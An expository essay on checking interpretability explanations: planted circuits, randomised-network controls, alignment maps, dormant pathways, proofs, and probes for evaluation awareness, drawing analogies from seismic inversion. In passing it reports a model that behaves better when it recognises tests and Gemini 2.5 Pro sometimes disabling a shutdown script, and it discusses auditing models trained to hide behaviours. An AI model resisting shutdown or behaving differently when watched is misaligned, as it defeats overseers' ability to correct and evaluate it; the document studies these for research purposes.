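In the tests with planted circuits, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues specified the task each search had to explain, so the search only had to find the relevant parts of the network. A developer worried about an unknown problem in a language model would need to find the behaviour first. No test described here requires an auditor to find both a hidden behaviour and its circuit after both were planted in a large language model.

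### Are planted answers too easy to find?

A planted mechanism may stand out more than one that emerges from ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues compared the planted circuit in their network for indirect object identification with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the same task in GPT-2. In the planted network, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the output 99 percent of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never did. In GPT-2, swapping a component changed the output an average of 2.8 percent of the time if it was in the circuit and 0.9 percent if it was outside, excluding one component whose status is unclear.

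Some of this difference has other causes. The planted circuit assigns each step to an entire layer, while the GPT-2 circuit consists of individual attention heads. The proposed GPT-2 circuit may also be wrong in places. But the difference is so large that a method could easily find the planted circuit and still do poorly on GPT-2.

Planting a circuit can also remove the redundancy that makes ordinary networks hard to explain. In 69 of their networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of components outside the circuit together during training, to discourage backups like those in GPT-2. Tests on such networks cannot reveal what a method does when there are two circuits, which strengthens Chen and colleagues' objection to scoring methods against a single correct circuit.

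Planted properties can also leave artificial traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each given extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations over the first few tokens. Adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the extra training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to produce recipes.

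An AI agent with this information identified the general aim of the extra training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. But the method needs a copy of the model from before the extra training. The chat-only agents also used simple prompts rather than the elaborate ones that did best in AuditBench.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to favour one subject all the time because every training example concerned it. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

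Cywiński and colleagues found that a model's training data can greatly affect a test. In the first version of their study, they trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, and tools that read activations revealed the word unrealistically well. They then retrained it with ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret. After that, neither these tools nor the questioning methods worked well when the auditor asked for the word directly.

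Other evidence suggests that planted networks can be reasonably realistic. Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained normally on the same small tasks. In the task they examined most closely, the two had very similar weight distributions, while the Tracr network's distribution was far from both. When the researchers removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the accuracy of their networks also followed that of the normally trained ones more closely than Tracr's did (a correlation of 0.80, against 0.57). But networks with similar weight distributions can still organise a calculation differently, and all of these networks are tiny and do only one task.

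Planting an answer can also make it harder to find than usual. The small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks may have put some search methods at a disadvantage. The AuditBench models had extra training to resist questioning, which a model with an accidental flaw would not have had.

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a minimum test, arguing that a method that fails on small, clean networks will not give faithful results on the largest ones. That is reasonable when the failure does not depend on how the answer was planted. It is harder to generalize from a success to ordinary networks, and varying the planting method helps to show how widely a success might apply. In AuditBench, having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents, but helped little or not at all on the hardest models trained on conversations.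 Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

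## How can a claim about an ordinary network be checked?

Nobody has planted a mechanism in an ordinary network, so researchers must test explanations of it without a known answer to check them against. They can look for tests for which rival explanations predict different results, or run the same analysis on an untrained network. They can also limit how freely they fit an explanation to the network, or use the explanation to prove something about the network's outputs.

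### Adding tests until fewer circuits fit

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong by unruly abstractions, applies increasingly demanding tests to rival circuits in a network that computes XOR. The network has only two hidden layers of two neurons each, so the author could try every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections between them. Several different subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, as in Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search.

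The author first compared only outputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or stretching an input such as (0, 1) to (0, 10), made the subcircuits' outputs differ from the full network's, but subcircuits 34 and 44 still behaved too similarly to tell apart. The author then repeated the comparison on a network trained with almost no noise. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on stretched ones, so the tests still didn't identify a single best subcircuit.

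The next post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changes activations inside the network. When the author set neurons in the circuit to values within their normal range, subcircuit 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better than 44 did. Tests with more extreme values were less informative because most subcircuits passed them. They probably passed because the neurons' response flattens at the extremes, so all large values have much the same effect.

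Every subcircuit failed when neurons outside it were set to extreme values, because the output changed when it should have stayed the same. This does not show that the excluded neurons matter when the network runs normally, since a neuron may have a large effect at values it never takes and almost none at its normal values.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, swaps activations between two runs on different inputs. It divides the network into the circuit and everything else, and scores four kinds of swap.

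| Score | What the author swaps | Result if the circuit explains the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's activations from run 1 go into run 2 | The answer from run 1 returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's activations from run 2 go into run 1 | The answer from run 1 disappears |
| Completeness | Everything else from run 1 goes into run 2 | The answer from run 1 does not return |
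| Independence | Everything else from run 2 goes into run 1 | The answer from run 1 stays |

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only subcircuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence. These two scores tend to favour large circuits. A circuit containing the whole network would pass automatically, because there is nothing outside it to swap, so researchers should also compare the circuits' sizes.

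The extra tests therefore reduced the leading candidate sets of neurons from two to one. Several ways of connecting the neurons in subcircuit 34 remained, all with the same scores. Similarly, wider offsets in a seismic survey rule out most pairs of depth and speed but leave some that still fit.

In a language model, where nobody can list every circuit, the best of those tested may still be wrong.

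### Would a random network give the same result?

An explanation can also win such a comparison without describing anything the network has learned. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty succeeds by chance.

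*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold, although the model had learned nothing. The researchers do not expect these correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests.

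A probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance, and this problem is harder to correct. Even a random network produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", and the probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews. The probe's success therefore comes from the text and from its own training.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with random networks as well as with chance. If researchers run the same analysis on B random networks, the p-value is

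p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In a larger test, the researchers used 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The probes' success against guessing was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. BERT may still represent sentiment. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in later layers, and a better test might confirm it.

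The control did not eliminate every finding. Probes trained to identify parts of speech still did significantly better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, although this margin was much smaller than the margin over the simpler baseline.

In another test, the researchers trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. The output of the random layers accounted for about 38 percent, and the final layers of the trained model accounted for clearly more. The trained layers therefore add information about location, but much of it is already in the embeddings. A comparison with a completely random network would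 not have separated these two contributions.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models.

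They then scored 100 units from each autoencoder with a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a unit and describes what the unit responds to. It then sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and judges from the description whether the highlighting is right. A high score means the description predicts where the unit is active.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues also found that the scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. A control that works on a small model may therefore not work on a large one.

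High scores on a random network are less surprising given that many of its units respond to only one or a few tokens, and a description such as "active on the word 'bank'" is easy to write and confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, which would fit with units that respond to more abstract properties. It was generally lower in the random models and did not increase in later layers.

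A wide spread does not prove abstraction either. In one control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, and the units' activity spread widely because the same word had a different input each time. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing meaningful there.

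In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the directions that its units represent at random values. In another, they did the same to the weights that determine which inputs activate each unit. In a third, they let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points.

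These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

The third version, called "soft-frozen", is less random than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees, and up to 36 percent of its squared length could come from training. Good results from this version therefore show that learning beyond this limit barely improves the scores, but they do not show that learned directions are unnecessary.

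Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of four types of autoencoder accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation, but one of these closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, which has a fixed number of active units on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real activations, even the best type recovered only 43 percent, mostly the common ones.

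### What is a fair random network?

A comparison with a random network is useful only if the random network keeps everything that the claim is not about. Heap and colleagues' noise control doesn't do this for most claims, because it removes the link between a word and its embedding. A result better than the control's therefore shows little more than that the model received consistent input.

The size of the random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues made most of their random networks by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also used the initial Pythia models, from before training, whose weights were of a different size. On several measures, the networks with matched weights resembled the trained models more closely than the initial models did. Someone who used only the initial models could mistake an effect of weight size for an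 effect of learning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls. If researchers claim that a particular block of layers computes something, they can randomise that block and keep the others. If they claim that a network learned something late in training, they can compare it with an earlier checkpoint. To test a claim about individual neurons, they can rotate the activations, which mixes the neurons together but preserves all the linear information. Rotation is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe, which should do equally well before and after it.

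Researchers also have to treat the random networks the same way as the trained one. If they try twenty settings on the trained network and report the best result, they should try the same twenty on each random network. Even then, a randomised control can only show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, so two incompatible explanations of the same network may both pass it.

### How much freedom should a fit have?

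Interchange interventions seem stricter than probes because they change the network's behaviour. Researchers often do not know where a network stores an intermediate value, so they train an alignment map to find it. The map converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables, one or more of which should hold the value. The researcher swaps those variables between two runs, converts the full set back into activations, and lets the network continue.

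Distributed alignment search normally limits the map to a rotation or a similar linear change. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers can use any reversible map instead, then any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each possible answer must be reachable from some setting of each layer's activations. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

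Suppose a network adds three numbers by an unknown method, and a researcher proposes that it adds the first two before adding the third. Since every input produces different activations, the map between activations and the proposed sums can act as a lookup table. For the input 1, 2 and 5, the table gives 3 as the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher replaces this 3 with 7, the corresponding sum from a run on 3, 4 and 9. The table then supplies whatever activations make the later layers output 12, the sum of 7 and 5. The output matches the researcher's proposal, but the network may never have added the first two numbers separately.

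Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on several Pythia models with the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name in the sentence is repeated. With random weights, the models reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task, which a network with random weights cannot.

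Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The alignment was less accurate after training than before. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become less varied late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

More flexible maps also erased differences between layers that had looked informative. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the intermediate values much more accurately in the early layers than in the third. The more flexible maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer.

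Geophysicists face a similar problem when a wavelet is too long, but they can estimate how much of its fit comes from the freedom its extra length allows. Researchers have no agreed way to make this estimate for alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier work on probes never settled the same question.

Testing a map on new data helps only if the data differ enough from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but failed when all the names were new. The maps had presumably learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

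A random network can also show whether a map is too flexible. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a map with eight layers was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance improved. That makes the linear result more believable, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

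### A patch that succeeds by another route

Even a patch along a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0 in normal use, so only the third carries x to the output.

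Suppose the network's activations are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. A researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. The first unit is 4 higher in the second run, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

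The patch changed the output exactly as if it had replaced the stored number, but the third unit still holds 1. The first unit differed between the two runs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the second unit, which can affect the output but normally does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the indirect object task, where they patched information about the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in a multilayer perceptron and another in the model's running total. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent would eliminate the lead, and a negative figure means the lead grew.

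| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole perceptron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Such parts are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. Patching the whole layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name, but patching one direction within it did. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect, as expected if the patch worked through a dormant pathway.

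The direction in the running total did much better. When Makelov and colleagues trimmed it in a similar way, patching along it still reduced the lead by 127.5 percent. Earlier work on GPT-2 also suggested that information about name order passes through this place. They therefore allow patches along single directions, but ask for other evidence that the direction matters.

Dormant pathways may also explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact in a model's output even if the layer does not seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. Either could work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

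### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which some of them had developed. They object to the word "illusion", arguing that these patches reveal real facts about how networks represent information. They also question the GPT-2 evidence, arguing that a patch that changes only 4.2 percent of predictions has failed to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, they report accuracies of around 85 percent.

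Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer. A part that removes nearly half of the lead will seldom change the prediction alone, but three such parts together would, which is a good reason not to ignore the 46.7 percent. However, the low accuracy means the example does not show how the illusion would look when a patch reliably controls the model's answers.

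The reply's main technical objection is that the test seems to reject a correct explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the patch changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the third unit passes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem.

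However, rescaling does not fix the test in this network, because the misleading direction then passes too. The network has a single output, so whatever direction the researcher starts with, only one direction remains after removing everything disconnected from that output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test can tell a correct direction from a misleading one. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

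One can also describe the copying network as calculating x − x + x, with two contributions that cancel in normal use. Makelov and colleagues accept that a different choice of coordinates would swap the "correct" and "misleading" directions in this toy network. They argue that the same swap in a real model would mix activations from separate components, which is harder to justify. Geiger is also listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of their paper, so the disagreement may have been more about how to describe the effect than whether it occurs.

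### Turning an explanation into a proof

Tests on examples leave other examples untested. For a small enough network, researchers can try to use an explanation of how it works to prove how accurate it is across all inputs. One such attempt grew out of a disagreement about networks that combine rearrangements. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a mathematical group called S₅. Each network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from doing both in order, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

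Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks use matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In this account, the network scores a possible answer c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

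Stander and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and concluded that the networks use cosets, which are certain sets of group members. For example, all the rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place form a coset. If one rearrangement moves an object from second place to fourth, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to first, the combination must move the object from second to first. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined rearrangement.

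Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two accounts, which they call a ρ-set. It is a finite set of vectors that each matrix rearranges among themselves. For S₅, one example is the five corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. All the rearrangements that send one particular corner to another particular corner form a coset, so the same vectors can look like evidence for matrices or for cosets.

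To test their explanation, they used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network. Such a proof can start with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. If the idealised network always scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, and each of the real network's scores differs from the ideal by at most 2, then the real network must score the right answer at least 1 point above any other. If the explanation is badly wrong, the differences will be too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

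For this task, researchers can also find the exact accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs. A proof is only useful as a test of the explanation if it takes less computation than that, because it then has to rely on structure that the explanation identifies. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues obtained a proof that was about three times faster than checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on S₅. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

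This favours their account over the earlier ones as a description of the whole network, but it does not show that the earlier ones were false. An explanation can be right about part of a network and still leave out details that a proof needs. It is also unclear why some networks lack a strong guarantee. They may work differently, or the proof may allow for larger errors than actually occur. Another explanation might also support an equally short proof.

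Proofs of this kind are much harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, so checking every input is impossible and a proof would have to rely on a short description of the network. Gross and colleagues (2024) had already tried the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that a key obstacle was the build-up of small, unexplained errors. Without a description of how these errors behave, a proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, and the total allowance soon exceeds the margin by which the right answer outscores the others.

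## Does an explanation have to be the only one that fits?

Even after careful checking, several explanations of a language model may survive. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Méloux and colleagues, who counted the explanations of small XOR networks, suggest that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits if it lets people predict or control the network. On this view, the two sides in the dispute over dormant pathways had different aims. Makelov and colleagues worried that a patch could misrepresent the mechanism, while their critics replied that people can still use distributed alignment search to predict and control the output.

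Méloux and colleagues also point to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian version. The two assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. That is a reason to tolerate rival explanations that agree everywhere, but two circuits that agree on every input tried so far may still disagree on others.

Neel Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal.

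One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. If the model was reacting to signs of a test, the zero was misleading, no matter which signs they were. The conclusion would change if the subtraction itself disturbed the model and caused the bad behaviour.

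### The case for finding the real mechanism

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao's first argument is about questions that a model's behaviour cannot settle, such as whether it is scheming. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values sees only fragments, which may mislead. A debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once, and Gao hopes a mechanistic account would do the same.

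The second argument is about future models, which Gao expects to differ greatly from current ones. Someone who doesn't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working. Understanding why it works gives researchers a better chance of building a method that lasts, or at least of foreseeing its failure.

Gao acknowledges that full understanding has no watertight definition and may be impossible. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. There has still been progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads, while Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret.

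A commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter still wants ambitious work to continue, because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

The two positions are closer on uniqueness than they seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, but warns that explanations that fit the same data can differ arbitrarily on new data. A pragmatist who wants predictions about next year's model therefore also faces Gao's problem. The paper also points out that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Both sides need to know which rival explanations still fit the data and where their predictions differ.

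### When the decision needs one answer

Geophysicists already decide whether they need a unique answer by what they will use it for. The low frequencies missing from seismic data matter for calculating porosity but hardly for mapping layers. Cooke and Cant add in their CSEG Recorder article that the missing frequencies are a problem for someone scanning for gas only if they identify gas by absolute impedance. They therefore recommend using an inversion that returns one model to map layers, and an inversion that returns many to build a reservoir model.

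Even the porosity calculation may not have to give a single answer. Suppose two models fit the data, one with an impedance of 8 units in the reservoir and the other with 9.6, and porosity in this field is 40 percent minus 2.5 points per unit of impedance. The models then give porosities of 20 and 16 percent. If the company will develop the field at any porosity above 12 percent, it can go ahead without knowing which model is right. If its minimum is 18 percent, it needs to drill a well to find out.

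Pickering and Bickel (2006) turn this into a rule in *The Value of Seismic Information*. Information has value only if it could change someone's beliefs about an uncertainty that matters, could change the decision, and is worth its price. In their example, an oilfield has 12 possible drilling sites, each with a 75 percent chance of success. Each well costs $5 million, and a successful one brings in $50 million. A survey that is right 75 percent of the time would either raise a site's chance of success to 90 percent or lower it to 50 percent.

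At 50 percent, a well is still worth 0.5 × 50 − 5 = $20 million on average. A company that can afford all 12 wells would drill them whatever the survey found, so the survey is worth nothing to it. A company that can afford only six has to choose between sites, and the same survey is worth about $45 million. (Pickering worked for a company that sells such surveys, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.)

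The same reasoning applies to another case in Nanda's post. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

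A rival explanation is that the model prefers to keep running but obeys a sufficiently clear order. Adding the clear order makes sense under either explanation, so a developer can settle the prompt without choosing between them, but has to choose before deciding whether to trust the model without that order. One test would be to shut the model down when it has no task left. If it resisted only because two instructions confused it, it should not resist then.

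Decision-makers often use an explanation that someone else produced for another purpose. An impedance model made for mapping may later be used to calculate porosity, and other researchers may use a published direction to support claims its makers never tested. That is a good reason to report the other explanations that still fit the data, even when they make no difference to the first decision.

### What to report

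*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to begin by declaring the task. They state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(what the network did, what e predicted)

over the declared questions, where D is the penalty for a mismatch. If the questions are interchange interventions chosen evenly and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, L(e) is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy.

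Researchers should report the error of the best explanation they found, since a high error may mean that none of the allowed explanations is adequate. They should also report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and their analysis choices, and compare the result with those from randomised networks. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. They should also say whether their claim is about description, prediction, cause or mechanism.

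Under these rules, researchers can still declare a task that suits their favourite explanation, but readers can see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

Researchers could borrow two steps from well ties by naming the most serious rival explanations and reserving a test on which those rivals predict different results. Comparison with a randomised network is not enough, because it doesn't rule out the harder rivals, which are other things the trained network may have learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the questions that reduce uncertainty the most, but as a direction for future work, not as one of its reporting rules.

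Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives another possible explanation for a published result. Chaudhary and colleagues had measured how strongly models of different sizes represent being tested. They left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high, and cited reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions. Noël points out that the wording of the prompts used to build the measure could also produce the high scores.

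The two explanations lead to different predictions for new wordings. A model that has seen the questions should score high under any wording, whereas an effect of one wording should disappear under others. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording on four Qwen models, and the small models outscored the large ones in exactly half. Noël concludes that the cause cannot be identified from the original pattern, but does not claim that wording was the cause in Chaudhary and colleagues' study.

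### An invented claim, worked through

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations and claims that the direction shows when the model believes it is being tested. This claim and all the results given for it below are invented, but the competing explanations come from real studies.

One rival explanation is that the direction responds to the layout of a benchmark, such as a question followed by four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, then rewrote user messages in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items.

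These figures don't quite prove that the probe misread the model. A model may reasonably treat a multiple-choice question as a possible test, even if the sender didn't intend one. The conversational items were opening lines from a dialogue data set, and such lines may contain no sign that they belong to a test.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, and its error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2 percent. That probe may have learned to recognise test situations, or it may have learned which data set each prompt came from, since its training and test prompts came from the same four sets.

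The other rival explanation is that the direction responds to particular words. Noël built directions from different wordings of "this is a test" and "this is ordinary use" while keeping the task identical. Directions from the same wording were almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.9995), but directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Depending on the wording, larger models seemed either more or less aware of being tested.

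A high score on the usual data set would not show which of these readings is correct. Noël found that a simple count of words could distinguish the data set's test prompts from its real user requests almost perfectly. Directions built from shuffled labels, which carry no information about testing, reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores.

Steering would not show which explanation is right either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". Pushing activations towards the evaluator side made models write more about being tested. That would happen whether the direction represented evaluation-related words or a belief about being tested.

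The researcher therefore writes three kinds of prompt on which the readings differ, 200 of each, and sets them aside. Prompts of the first two kinds contain none of the words used to build the direction.

| Reserved prompts | Score if the direction tracks belief | Score if it tracks layout | Score if it tracks words | Share flagged (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher pastes in a multiple-choice worksheet and asks for help tidying the page | Low | High | Low | 71% |
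| In casual chat, a user mentions sending the same message to twenty AI models and marking the replies against a key | High | Low | Low | 64% |
| A learner driver asks how examiners evaluate parking | Low | Low | High | 12% |

Before running these prompts, the researcher uses other data to set the threshold for flagging a prompt. To pass, the direction must flag at least 80 percent of the marking prompts and at most 20 percent of each of the other two kinds. Noël advises trying many wordings, so the researcher averages the directions from ten wordings and also scores each direction separately.

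The claim fails. A good report of the result might read:

The direction did not meet our pass mark as a measure of whether the model believes it is being tested. It flagged 64% of the marking prompts (95% interval 57–70), 71% of the worksheets (64–77) and 12% of the driving prompts (8–17). Neither layout alone nor test-related words alone would explain this pattern. The direction may respond to both layout and other signs of a test, or the model may mistake worksheets for tests. We cannot distinguish between these explanations. Directions built from single wordings flagged between 41% and 77% of the marking prompts. The gap between marking and driving prompts was 52 points for our direction and at most 15 points for twenty directions built from shuffled labels. We studied one model and did not test whether the direction affects its behaviour. This was the first use of the reserved prompts.

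A developer could still use this direction to choose which test prompts to rewrite in a more natural style. Both remaining explanations suggest that high-scoring prompts resemble tests, whether or not the model recognizes them as tests. But the developer could not take a low score as evidence that the model did not recognize a prompt as a possible test, because the direction missed 36 percent of the prompts that revealed the test.

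### What the extra check costs

The test would need little computing. Noël's main measurements on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Most of the effort would go into thinking of serious rival explanations and writing prompts that distinguish between them. People other than the researcher should read the prompts, because ambiguous wording would make the result hard to interpret. Prompts reserved for the test also can't be used to build a better direction.

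A check can be too unreliable to be worth doing. The CSEG Recorder's *Estimating the Value of Geophysics Decision Analysis* describes a well with an 80 percent chance of hitting a sand-filled channel. Drilling without seismic data is worth $600,000 on average. If the company buys data that are right 90 percent of the time and drills only when they show a channel, the average rises to about $920,000 after paying $100,000 for the data. On the same figures, the advantage disappears if the data are right only 72 percent of the time. Badly written prompts could likewise make a check on a network worse than no check, if they led a developer to discard a direction that worked.

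### When a reserved check wears out

After the failure, the researcher will probably try to remove the influence of layout and test again. If the researcher tests each attempt on the same 600 prompts, those prompts gradually become part of the data used for fitting. When a worthless direction has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty independent worthless directions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

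*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits how much a researcher can learn from reserved data. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the reserved data. If the two are close, the researcher learns little more than the training result, and so very little about the reserved data. Each time they differ, the algorithm uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops returning results when the budget runs out.

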